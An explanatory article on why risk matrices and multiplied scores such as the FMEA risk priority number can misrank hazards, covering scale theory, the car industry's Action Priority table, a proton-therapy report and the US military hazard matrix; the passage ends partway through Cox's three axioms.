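# Measurement flaws in risk matrices and multiplied risk scores

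## Risk scores, scales and expected loss

A risk score is a number that an organisation gives to a hazard to compare it with others and decide which to treat first. In the most common method, assessors rate the hazard's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, each on a short scale such as 1 to 5. They then multiply the two ratings or look up the pair in a risk matrix, which is a table that assigns a priority or colour to each combination of likelihood and severity.

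The method needs little data. According to *Safety Risk Matrices*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page for defence projects, it also draws attention quickly to the most significant issues and is easy for non-specialists to understand. Critics object that users multiply ranks as if they were quantities, ignore correlations between the factors, and reduce a range of possible outcomes to one product, so they sometimes rank a smaller risk above a larger one. These faults arise even with hazards that don't adapt to the scores, such as floods, falls and metal fatigue. An attacker who shifts to whatever the defender has left weak adds errors of a different kind.

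### A small risk register

The HSC Business Services Organisation's *Model matrix* (2026), a scheme for health bodies in Northern Ireland, rates likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and consequence from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Written examples define each consequence level. For legal claims, level 2 means less than £10,000, level 3 between £10,000 and £100,000, level 4 up to £1 million, and level 5 anything above that. Users multiply consequence by likelihood and sort the product into four grades: low (1 to 3), moderate (4 to 6), high (8 to 12) and extreme (15 to 25). The grades skip 7, 13 and 14 because no two whole numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to give them.

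That scheme describes its likelihood levels in words, such as "might happen or recur occasionally". United Lincolnshire Hospitals NHS Trust's *Risk Scoring Guide* (2018) attaches probabilities to them: 0.1% to 1% for level 2, 1% to 10% for level 3, 10% to 50% for level 4 and more than 50% for level 5. A level's band is the range of real values it covers.

The four hazards below are invented, but their levels follow these two schemes.

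| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Northern Irish grade | Lincolnshire grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood closes a clinic for good | 3 | 5 | 15 | Extreme | High |
| A patient falls on a ward | 5 | 2 | 10 | High | Moderate |
| A lost file leads to a claim of about £40,000 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Moderate | Low |
| A surgical error leads to a claim of about £4 million | 1 | 5 | 5 | Moderate | Low |

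A manager can use the register to treat risks in order of their products, with the flood first and the surgical error last, or according to their grades, which usually appear as colours. Each body set its own cut-offs for the grades, so a product of 15 is extreme in one scheme and only high in the other. Both schemes use the same 25 products, which also fill the matrix in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *general aviation policy framework appendix b*.

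A matrix can also assign ratings without multiplication. The NHS's *Clinical Safety Case Report* gives each cell its own rating from 1 to 5. The lost file would get a 2, for the second-lowest likelihood and the middle consequence. The surgical error would get a 3, for the lowest likelihood and the highest consequence. This table therefore ranks the surgical error above the lost file, the reverse of the order multiplication gives, though both schemes come from health services and have five levels a side.

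### Scale types and the test for a meaningful comparison

A classification from psychology helps explain how two reasonable schemes can disagree in this way. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) describes measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorts scales by how their numerals can be changed without losing information.

| Scale | What the numerals convey | Permissible relabelling | Example |
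|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity only | Any one-to-one exchange | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight, counts |

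Under this classification, a statement about measurements is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permissible relabelling changes whether it is true. "Twice as hot" is not meaningful on an interval scale, because 20 is double 10 in Celsius, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "Twice as long" is meaningful, because changing from metres to inches multiplies both lengths by the same factor. Probability, deaths and money are also measured on ratio scales.

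Likelihood and severity levels are ordinal. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the numerals don't show how much worse, so any rising sequence would work equally well. In the register, the lost file scores 2 × 3 = 6 and ranks above the surgical error, which scores 1 × 5 = 5. If the hospital numbered its severity levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 instead, the surgical error would score 1 × 7 = 7 and rank above the lost file, which would still score 6. The order would change even though the hazards and the assessors' judgements had not. This is a relabelling reversal, in which two risks swap ranks when someone gives the levels different numerals in the same order.

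Organisations can choose from several numberings, so the choice of 7 is less contrived than it may look. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists a number of them, including one that starts at 0 and one that doubles at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). With the doubling sequence on both axes, the lost file scores 2 × 4 = 8 and the surgical error scores 1 × 16 = 16. With levels from 0 to 4, the lost file scores 1 × 2 = 2 and the surgical error scores 0 × 4 = 0, which implies that a £4 million claim carries no risk.

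If one hazard is at least as high as another on both axes, and higher on one, every numbering with positive numerals ranks it first. But when one hazard is more likely and the other more severe, suitable numerals can produce either order. This is the case for 100 of the 300 pairs of cells in a five-by-five matrix. Engineers who multiply three ranks in failure analysis have the same problem.

Multiplying real quantities passes the test. If the lost file has a 0.5% chance a year and would cost £40,000, the product is £200 a year. If the surgical error has a 0.05% chance a year and would cost £4 million, the product is £2,000 a year. Converting pounds to pence multiplies both products by 100 and doesn't change their order.

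Level numbers can also support arithmetic if their bands are designed for it. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces an index from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, in which users add a frequency number to a severity number. If each level stands for a fixed multiple of the level below, typically ten times, the sum behaves as the logarithm of the risk, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original quantities. Multiplying the level numbers does not measure risk, because it multiplies two logarithms.

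### The dispute over Stevens's rule

Stevens used his classification of scales to decide which statistics researchers may compute. They may take the median of ordinal data, because relabelling the values without changing their order leaves the same case in the middle, but a mean requires at least an interval scale. He immediately softened this rule by granting "a kind of pragmatic sanction" to psychologists' common practice of computing means from ordinal scores, which often gave fruitful results. He added that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

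Others rejected the rule outright. Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, told a comic story about a retired professor who sells shirt numbers to college teams from a machine. The freshmen complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low. The professor protests that shirt numbers may not be added, but a statistician replies that the numbers "don't remember where they came from" and does the calculation anyway. The machine's whole stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3, a gap of ten standard errors. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, a fair draw would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. Arithmetic that the rule forbids on nominal data had therefore exposed apparent tampering with the machine.

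Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that Lord's story obeys Stevens's rule. On their reading, the shirt numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the statistician's conclusion is about the machine's bias towards low numbers, which the mean measures on an interval scale. They also point to a less-read reply of 1954, in which Lord accepted that someone who wants an unambiguous conclusion about an ordinal property, independent of the numbering, should use methods that rely on order alone.

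Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to banning statistics by scale type because "it does not work". Analysts have broken the ban many times and learned true and useful things. They also argued that a set of numbers has no single fixed type, and that the right type depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows. At a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets, the number 126 identified the winner, but one guest also used it to estimate how many people had come. Velleman and Wilkinson still thought it proper, once an analyst has reached a conclusion, to ask what type of scale the conclusion requires and whether the data could plausibly have it.

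That check, which comes from Stevens's opponents, is reason enough to scrutinise a multiplied risk score. A manager who deals with the lost file before the surgical error because 6 exceeds 5 is drawing a conclusion about hazards, so Lord's defence does not apply. The conclusion is justified only if the numerals are roughly proportional to the losses and probabilities they represent. In the Northern Irish scheme they are not, because severity 5 counts for five-thirds as much as severity 3, while the smallest claim at level 5 is ten times the largest at level 3.

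A score may still identify most of the worst hazards or lead to better decisions than unaided discussion. But its users have to show this by comparing the scores with independent evidence. The useful results that psychologists got with their own data do not justify the scores that risk managers use. Feedback is also scarce in this field because, as Krisper observes, years may pass between an assessment and the event it concerns.

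### Expected loss as the yardstick

The usual outside standard is expected loss, the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the possible losses are L₁, L₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

When only one loss is possible, the formula reduces to probability times severity, the product that a multiplied score imitates. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people have calculated such averages since the 17th century, but that "risk" took on this meaning only with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American analysis of nuclear accidents. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists other technical uses, in which the word means the unwanted event, its cause, or its probability alone.

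Expected loss is also practical because the expected losses of separate hazards add up to the expected total. A manager can therefore compare how much the same spending on prevention would save in different places. Sums of level numbers can't be interpreted this way.

The register scores the surgical error below the lost file, although its expected loss is ten times as high, at £2,000 a year against £200. This is a rank reversal, in which a score places a risk with lower expected loss above one with higher expected loss. A relabelling reversal is a different defect. It shows that the order depends on the choice of numerals, but not which order is right. Krisper gives an example of a rank reversal with oil leaks. A car that drips half a litre a week scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, making 6. A plane that spills 100 litres every half-year scores 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, making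 4. Krisper puts the car at about 100 litres a year and the plane at 200, but half a litre a week comes to only 26 litres a year, so the reversal is worse than he states. It also depends on how the assessor rounds the plane's frequency. Twice a year lies between his "monthly" and "yearly" levels, and if the assessor rounds up to monthly, the plane scores 8 and correctly ranks above the car.

Wide bands make such errors hard to avoid. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that where each level spans a factor of ten, the risk within a single cell varies by a factor of 100. The lost file's cell covers expected losses from £10 a year (0.1% of £10,000) to £1,000 (1% of £100,000). Giving the same level or score to risks of very different size is called range compression. The risk analyst Tony Cox later worked out conditions that a matrix must meet to avoid the worst reversals.

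Most hazards have more than one possible outcome, so choosing a single severity level introduces error even before the scores are multiplied. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust warns that staff scoring ward falls tend to pair the frequency of all falls (daily, level 5) with the severity of the worst (a hip fracture, level 4), which gives 20. The trust tells them to use severity 1 or 2 instead, because most falls cause little or no injury, which gives 5 or 10. It is right that 20 combines the frequency of one outcome with the severity of another. But if 95 falls in 100 cost £100 each and the other five, with fractures, cost £20,000 each, the expected loss per fall is £95 + £1,000 = £1,095. Fractures account for more than nine-tenths of that loss, and the corrected score leaves them out. A separate entry for fractures would include them, but splitting one hazard into several entries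 makes each look smaller, a weakness that the Ministry of Defence also lists.

Some people reject expected loss itself. Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), an essay from a campaign group, attacks the doctrine that probability and consequence are interchangeable and that public policy should minimise their product. An activity that kills one person every year and one with a yearly one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people both have an expected loss of one death a year. Someone averse to catastrophe will think the second worse, because the sudden loss of a whole town destroys things that scattered deaths do not. Others care about who bears the risk, whether they agreed to it and whether they share in the benefit, all of which expected loss leaves out.

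The expected-loss formula can account for aversion to catastrophe, because the analyst chooses how to measure severity. An analyst may count a thousand deaths in one event as worse than a thousand single deaths, then average the weighted figures. Consent and fairness are harder to include because they concern relations between people as well as amounts of harm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) instead defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. A decision-maker can then see the full range of outcomes and their likelihoods, and apply whatever weights seem right.

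These objections give little support to multiplying levels. A hospital that is averse to catastrophes would want one £4 million claim to count for more than a hundred £40,000 claims, but under the 1-to-5 numbering it counts for less than two of them.

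## The risk priority number in failure analysis

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find faults in a design or production process. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail, traces the causes and effects of each failure, and decides which ones need action. Besides likelihood and severity, the team usually rates how likely each fault is to slip past the existing checks. *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) dates the method's first use to the United States Army in 1949. The Apollo programme adopted it in 1963, and Ford brought it to the car industry in 1970. The quality standard IATF 16949 now requires it in that industry (Komatina, Marinković and colleagues, *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making*, 2025).

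The team ranks each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), with 10 the worst. A detection rank of 10 means the checks would almost certainly miss the failure. Multiplying the three ranks gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. The team then starts with the highest-scoring failures, or acts on every failure that scores above a cut-off such as 100.

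### One analysis, step by step

The car industry's current handbook divides an FMEA into seven steps. The example below is invented and takes place in a car assembly plant.

1. Planning: the team decides what to cover, here the stations that fit exhaust sensors and seats.
2. Structure analysis: it breaks the work at each station into smaller operations, such as pushing the sensor's plug into its socket.
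3. Function analysis: it writes down what each operation must achieve. The plug must lock in place and carry a signal.
4. Failure analysis: it names a failure mode (the plug sits loose), a cause (the worker can't reach the socket squarely) and an effect (the car emits more than the law allows).
5. Risk analysis: it ranks the failure for severity, occurrence and detection.
6. Optimisation: it chooses a remedy, gives someone a date to finish it by, and checks that it works.
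7. Documentation: it reports the results to managers and customers.

In the fifth step, the team rates severity by the failure's worst effect, regardless of how often it happens. The handbook reserves 10 for danger to life and 9 for breaches of the law, so the loose plug gets 9. The team rates occurrence for the cause, given the measures already in place to prevent it, and gives it 3. Detection depends on the best existing check, an electrical test at the end of the line, and also gets 3. A second failure, a wrinkled seat cover, is much less serious but more common and harder to spot.

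| Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sensor plug | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| Wrinkled seat cover | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

The plant would therefore deal with the seat cover first. If it acted only on scores of 100 or more, it could leave the plug alone.

### What multiplication does to the ranks

In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Wheeler (2011) points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of the three ranks produce only 120 different scores. The scores are unevenly spread. Only 17 of them are above 500, and none fall between 810 and 900 or between 900 and 1,000. A score of 360 is higher than the scores of 862 combinations, although it looks moderate on a scale that ends at 1,000.

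Up to 24 combinations share a single score. The 15 that score 360 include (10, 9, 4) and (4, 9, 10). In the car industry's older manual, the first meant a dangerous failure that arose without warning in about one vehicle in three and that engineers had a fair chance of catching at the design stage. The second meant an equally common flaw in fit and finish that engineers could not catch at that stage. Using fewer levels doesn't help. One of Wheeler's clients used only the ranks 1, 3, 6 and 9, and its 64 combinations produced 16 distinct scores.

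John Bowles had made a similar case in 2003. The journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), calls the method well documented and easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Besides the gaps and duplicate scores, it objects that the RPN treats ordinal ranks as quantities and responds unevenly to small changes. For example, raising the plug's severity by one level takes its score from 81 to 90, while raising its occurrence by one level takes it to 108, above the seat cover's score. One step on any factor adds the product of the other two ranks, so a step on the lowest-ranked factor changes the score most. If a team is unsure by one level on each factor of a (5, 5, 5) failure, the score could be anything from 64 to 216.

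Like the levels in the health-service schemes, the ranks are not proportional to real quantities. An occurrence rank of 9 stood for failures in about one vehicle in three. If the ranks were proportional to frequency, rank 1 would stand for one vehicle in 27, which no manufacturer would regard as the lowest failure rate worth recording. Krisper identifies a further problem with the severity scale, which combines four kinds of effect in one sequence: annoyances, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions, and threats to safety.

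Relabelling a scale can therefore reverse an RPN ranking. If the plant numbers its top two severity levels 18 and 20 instead of 9 and 10, the plug scores 18 × 3 × 3 = 162 and overtakes the seat cover, which still scores 100. A breach of the law counts as 2.25 times as bad as a wrinkled seat cover under the original numbering and 4.5 times as bad under the new one, although the team chose neither ratio.

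### Which comparisons are safe

With three factors, as with two, a comparison is safe when one failure ranks at least as high as the other on every factor and higher on at least one. Under this dominance rule, a (9, 5, 5) failure always scores above a (4, 5, 5) failure.

In any other pair of failures with different combinations of levels, each failure is higher than the other on at least one factor. An analyst can rank either one first by choosing a factor on which it is higher and multiplying the numerals for its level and every level above by a large enough constant. This multiplies that failure's score by the constant and leaves the other's unchanged. The renumbering that moved the plug ahead of the seat cover used this method with a constant of 2.

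The rule covers 165,375 of the 499,500 pairs of combinations, or about a third, compared with two-thirds in a five-by-five matrix. Adding a factor and using finer scales leaves a larger share of the comparisons to depend on the choice of numerals, even though it seems to make an assessment more precise. The same reasoning applies to any score that multiplies three ranks, including one that NVIDIA uses for AI hazards.

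Wheeler concludes that if a company has succeeded with RPNs, "that success did not come from the use of the RPN values". This slightly overstates the case, because the RPN correctly orders the pairs covered by the dominance rule if the ranks themselves are right. But any method that respects the order of the levels does the same, so those successes don't justify multiplying the ranks.

### The problem of detection

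Including detection in the RPN causes a problem that better rating numbers would not fix. Krisper objects that a good detection rank can sharply lower the RPN even though the hazard is just as severe. Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures that both score 240, one rated (10, 8, 3) and the other (3, 8, 10). The plant catches nearly all cases of the first before shipment, but one that escapes can kill a customer. Most cases of the second reach customers but cause only minor annoyance.

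There is a reasonable case for counting detection at all. If an inspection catches more faulty parts, fewer customers receive them, and the expected loss falls. A reader who commented on Wheeler's column proposed calculating this directly:

expected loss = probability of the fault × probability that the checks miss it × cost if it escapes

This multiplies real quantities instead of ranks. The same reader admitted that exact figures are far easier to get in theory than in practice.

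The RPN approximates this formula poorly. Suppose a better test misses one loose plug in 100 where the old one missed one in 10. The expected loss from plugs that reach customers falls by 90%, but if the detection rank moves from 4 to 3, the RPN falls by only 25%.

The score also gives prevention and inspection equal credit. Lowering the plug's occurrence rank from 3 to 1 reduces its RPN to 27, and so does lowering its detection rank from 3 to 1. If the plant only improves the test, however, it still makes as many loose plugs as before, has to repair them, and relies on the test never breaking down.

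### Repairs that put severity first

Experienced users knew that the RPN could hide dangerous failures. According to Quality Digest, the older practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. One of Wheeler's readers had teams sort failures into three classes by severity (9 to 10, 4 to 8, and 1 to 3) and use the RPN only within each class. Such rules prevent the worst mistakes by putting severity ahead of the RPN, but the order within a class still depends on the numerals.

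Wheeler suggests replacing the product with a three-digit code, made by ranking each factor from 1 to 5 and writing severity first, then occurrence, then detection. A failure coded 423 comes before one coded 355. Each of the 125 combinations has its own code, and renumbering the levels doesn't change the order of the failures as long as the levels stay in the same order.

A reader raised a weakness in the code by asking whether a failure coded 799 or one coded 811 is the higher risk. Wheeler's method always ranks 811 higher, even though that failure almost never happens and the checks would almost always catch it. This ranking matches expected loss only if each step in severity is so large that no difference in frequency or detection can outweigh it. That may be true of the step from a scratch to a death, but it is much less plausible for two neighbouring grades of inconvenience.

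*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) proposes another method that avoids arithmetic on the ranks. It uses the team's qualitative ratings without converting them into arbitrary numbers.

Some practitioners are more concerned with the quality of the analysis than with how it is scored. One of Wheeler's readers complained that teams often define failures vaguely and list irrelevant causes, and that no scoring method can make up for this. Wheeler accepts that an FMEA is worth doing before production starts, when there are no data, because it may reveal something the engineers have overlooked. He objects to multiplying the scores, and a team can keep its list of failures without doing that.

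### Action Priority

The car industry gave up the RPN in 2019, in a joint handbook from the German car industry's association and its American counterpart, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG). AIAG (2019) announced the handbook on 3 June. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), published by the German association's quality management centre, VDA QMC, explains that suppliers to both European and North American manufacturers had to rate the same failures on two different sets of tables. The two organisations began by aligning those tables and ended up merging their manuals.

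The handbook replaces the RPN with a lookup table called Action Priority, which assigns High, Medium or Low to each of the 1,000 combinations. In a set of AIAG slides titled *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, Gray (2019) justifies the change by pointing out that 21 combinations have the same RPN of 80, though their severities range from 1 to 10. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Anackovski and colleagues reproduce the table for severities of 9 and 10 as follows.

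| Occurrence | Detection 7–10 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | High | High | High | Medium |
| 2–3 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

For a High failure, the team must either find a way to improve the controls or document why the present ones are adequate. For a Medium failure, it should do one of these, and for a Low failure, it may take action.

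The table uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order does not change the result. This removes the relabelling reversal and the false precision of a scale that seems to have 1,000 points. Of the two failures from Quality Digest, the table also gives a High rating to the one that can kill but not to the minor annoyance.

The three grades don't separate every such pair. Wheeler's dangerous failure and his flaw in fit and finish, which tied at 360, are both rated High. The loose plug and the wrinkled seat cover are both rated Low, so the team is free to ignore a fault that breaks the law. Range compression occurs here too, because three grades for 1,000 combinations inevitably group very different risks together.

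The detection rank can still hide a severe failure. At a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 3, improving the detection rank from 7 to 4 moves a potentially fatal failure from High to Low. Of the 200 combinations with a severity of 9 or 10, 36 are Low, including all those with an occurrence of 1, even if the checks would never catch the fault. Anackovski and colleagues stress that the grades rank the need for further action, not risk. On that reading, a Low grade for a deadly but well-controlled failure is reasonable, but nobody should use the grades to report how dangerous a product is.

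The boundaries between the grades are a matter of judgement. Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement of the Risk Assessment System*, devised two alternative tables with equal numbers of categories for the three factors and compared the results with the original. A committee that disliked the handbook's trade-offs could adopt others, and the ordinal ranks alone would not show which table was better. The ranks are also uncertain, and near a boundary a disagreement of one level changes the grade. Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment*, cite work that uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, to test how much this uncertainty matters.

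The grades also aren't enough for a team to decide what to do first. Komatina and colleagues studied the sewing of leather upholstery at a car-parts supplier in Serbia, where 16 of 27 failures were graded High or Medium. One of the Medium failures had a higher RPN than one of the High failures. To rank the 16, the researchers combined the RPN with each remedy's cost-effectiveness, the time it would take, and its effect on production. They chose the RPN because it provides a number. The handbook had removed the RPN because it was unreliable, and using it again within a grade brings back the relabelling problem there.

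Action Priority has nevertheless spread. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), the American engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced it. Oancea and colleagues describe a pilot system for laser cutting that uses the grades in live production.

### Why a proton-therapy report kept the RPN

The RPN remains in use in radiotherapy, where a recent report defends it while conceding nearly every criticism. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, studied proton therapy, which treats tumours with a beam of protons. Clinics check each patient's plan by measuring the dose, by analysing the machine's log files, or by recalculating the dose with independent software. Experts ranked 44 failure modes in 20 steps of the treatment process, first on the assumption that there was no such check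 and then for each type of check. The comparison uses the formula

reduction = 1 − (sum of RPNs with the check ÷ sum of RPNs without it)

Log files reduced the total by 40.3%, measurement by 34.7% and recalculation by 8.5%.

An appendix lists weaknesses of the RPN, including the problems already raised with multiplied ranks and duplicate scores. It adds that errors in the ranks compound, and one earlier study found that experienced assessors' scores varied by a factor of ten. Teams also find it hard to separate occurrence from detection because they disagree about what counts as catching an error in time. A cut-off for an acceptable score at one clinic cannot be applied at another.

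Emert and colleagues give several reasons for using the RPN despite its flaws. One is continuity with TG-100, the American guideline that established this kind of analysis in radiotherapy. They also use the RPN for a narrower purpose than usual, to measure how much each check changes the scores of one treatment process from a common starting point, and not to judge whether any score is acceptable. They add up the scores before calculating a percentage so that trivial failures with large relative changes don't dominate the result. They claim only that the RPN tends to rise with the underlying risk, and they set four conditions for its use: the same scoring rules throughout, comparisons with the same no-check baseline, conclusions drawn from broad patterns and not single scores, and an acknowledgement that the uncertainty is only approximate unless someone analyses it more fully.

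Detection is less of a problem here than in a factory's list of priorities, since these checks are meant to catch errors before they harm the patient. The percentages are harder to defend. A score that merely rises with risk can be used to put risks in order, but a percentage reduction in a sum depends on the size of every number. For example, suppose the car plant can afford either a better plug test, which lowers the plug's detection rank from 3 to 1, or a better seat inspection, which lowers the seat cover's from 5 to 2.

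| Option | Total with severity 9 numbered 9 | Reduction | Total with severity 9 numbered 18 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 181 | – | 262 | – |
| Better plug test | 127 | 30% | 154 | 41% |
| Better seat inspection | 121 | 33% | 202 | 23% |

Both columns of totals use the same scoring rules and the same baseline for each option, but the better investment changes with the numbering. The order would hold under any numbering if one check left every failure ranked no higher on any factor than the other check did, which is the dominance rule applied to whole methods. The checks in proton therapy don't meet this condition because each is strongest against different failures. The gap between 40.3% and 34.7% may therefore depend on the numbers assigned to the ranks, and rescoring the 44 failures with other numberings would show whether it does.

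The report's main recommendation, that clinics combine the methods according to their strengths, relies less on those totals. Log files did best against failures in delivering and recording the treatment, measurement gave broad protection from planning through to delivery, and recalculation was essential for errors in images, models and dose calculations. Emert and colleagues warn clinics not to use the ranking to justify replacing one method with another.

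## The military hazard matrix and Cox's theorem

The United States military's risk matrix, like the car industry's Action Priority table, assigns a rating directly to each combination of levels. It is part of MIL-STD-882, the military's standard for controlling hazards in weapons, vehicles, buildings and software. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, names the 1993 edition among the standards that encouraged many other organisations to adopt matrices. Users do no arithmetic with the levels, so arithmetic cannot be the cause of any flaws in the matrix.

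### A table of 20 ratings

The first edition appeared on 15 July 1969 and had 22 pages, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends a 2012 text and has 106 pages. Its matrix is unlikely to disappear soon. NDIA (2023), an association of American defence companies, published a review that identified 31 non-government candidates to replace the standard, and the reviewers decided that any replacement must work with a compatible risk matrix.

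The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012) sorts accidents into four severity categories by injury, environmental damage or financial loss. The worst category covers deaths as well as losses of $10 million or more. The standard has five probability levels, from Frequent to Improbable, and a sixth for eliminated hazards. It recommends using measured accident rates, but assessors without them may use descriptions such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item".

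| Probability | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

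The rating affects who must accept the risk before people or equipment encounter the hazard. In a sample scheme from the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), a programme manager could accept a Low risk, but a High one needed acceptance from the most senior procurement official in the service. Under the 2012 edition, a representative of the system's users must also agree to any Serious or High risk.

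The 1993 edition rejects multiplying level numbers because 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 all give the same product, which "hides information pertinent to prioritization". One of its sample matrices instead numbers the 20 cells from 1 to 20, in an order the edition calls somewhat arbitrary.

Relabelling can't cause reversals in such a table, but the ratings still depend on the judgement of whoever filled it in. The 1993 edition contains two sample matrices that sort hazards into the same four classes, from unacceptable to acceptable without review, but they differ in three of the 20 cells. For example, a frequent hazard of marginal severity is unacceptable in one matrix and only undesirable in the other.

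### Reversals caused by the bands

The 1993 edition also suggests numerical bands for probability. Frequent means more than 10%, Probable 1% to 10%, Occasional 0.1% to 1%, Remote between one in a million and one in a thousand, and Improbable anything less. The Remote band spans a factor of 1,000, while the two bands above it each span a factor of ten. According to slides from NDIA, a committee chose the numbers and had too few levels for each to span a factor of ten. The figure of one in a million came from work on munitions and seemed too small to approach.

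The four invented hazards below use these bands and the dollar limits from 2012 to show how far the ratings can depart from expected loss.

| Hazard | Cell | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chance in two million of losing $200,000 | Improbable, Marginal | Medium | $0.10 |
| A 0.9% chance of losing $90,000 | Occasional, Negligible | Low | $810 |
| A 0.2% chance of losing $10 million | Occasional, Catastrophic | High | $20,000 |
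| A 90% chance of losing $90,000 | Frequent, Negligible | Medium | $81,000 |

The Low hazard has an expected loss about 8,000 times that of the first Medium hazard, and the second Medium hazard has about four times the expected loss of the High one. These rank reversals occur even though no ranks were multiplied. The High and Low ratings don't overlap, because every High cell has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and every Low cell has one below $1,000.

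Assessors can also disagree about whether to use the probability for a single item or for the whole fleet. Suppose each aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 has one chance in 10,000 of an accident that costs $2 million. For a single aircraft, the probability is Remote and the rating is Medium. For the fleet, the chance of at least one such accident is about 9.5%, so the probability is Probable and the rating is High. According to the NDIA slides, the 1993 edition did not specify which probability its numbers referred to, whereas the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) applied them to the individual item.

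Even the names of the ratings vary. The Air Force's local rules for one of its test centres convert a risk rated Serious under the military standard to Medium on the centre's own matrix.

### Two fuel leaks

Cox's best-known example of a reversal, which Krisper retells, compares two leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. There are 16 ounces in a pound, so the first leak loses

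1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds a week,

more than five times as much as the second. Under the 1993 edition, an assessor could reasonably call both leaks Frequent. A spill of one ounce is Negligible, while a spill of ten pounds is Marginal or even Critical. The sample matrix for accepting risks then rates the larger leak Medium and the smaller one High.

The top probability level causes the problem because it has no upper limit. It includes both one spill a week and 840 spills a week, while the severity scale still separates an ounce from ten pounds. The assessor could avoid the reversal by counting a week's small spills as one event of 52.5 pounds. But the severity would then depend on the period chosen, and an hour's spills would total only five ounces.

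The example also assumes that harm is proportional to the amount of fuel. The matrix may be right if ten pounds can form a pool and catch fire while an ounce evaporates, but the larger spill, at 160 times the size, would have to do more than 840 times the harm to justify its higher rating. The 2012 dollar limits could also change the result. If each spill would cost less than $100,000 and do minimal environmental damage, both leaks are Negligible and Frequent, and both get a Medium rating. The matrix would then no longer reverse the order of the two leaks, but it would give unequal leaks the same rating, which is range compression.

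### Three requirements for a matrix

Cox also derived, from three axioms, what a matrix must look like to avoid the most serious reversals. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* sets out the argument.

Let *f* be a hazard's frequency and *s* its severity, both measured from 0 to 1, and let its risk be the product *fs*. Severity increases from left to right across the matrix, and frequency increases from bottom to top. The bottom-left cell is green, the lowest priority, and the top-right cell is red, the highest. Yellow cells have intermediate priority.

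1. **Weak consistency.** Every hazard in a red cell must have a higher risk than every hazard in a green cell. If (*f*, *s*) is in a red cell and (*f′*, *s′*) is in a green one, then *fs* > *f′s′*.
2. **Betweenness.** Any upward-sloping line that starts in a green cell and ends in a red one must pass through a cell of another colour. A small increase in frequency and severity then can't take a hazard straight from the lowest priority to the highest.
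3. **Consistent colouring.** Hazards with the same risk should have the same colour, as far as the grid allows.

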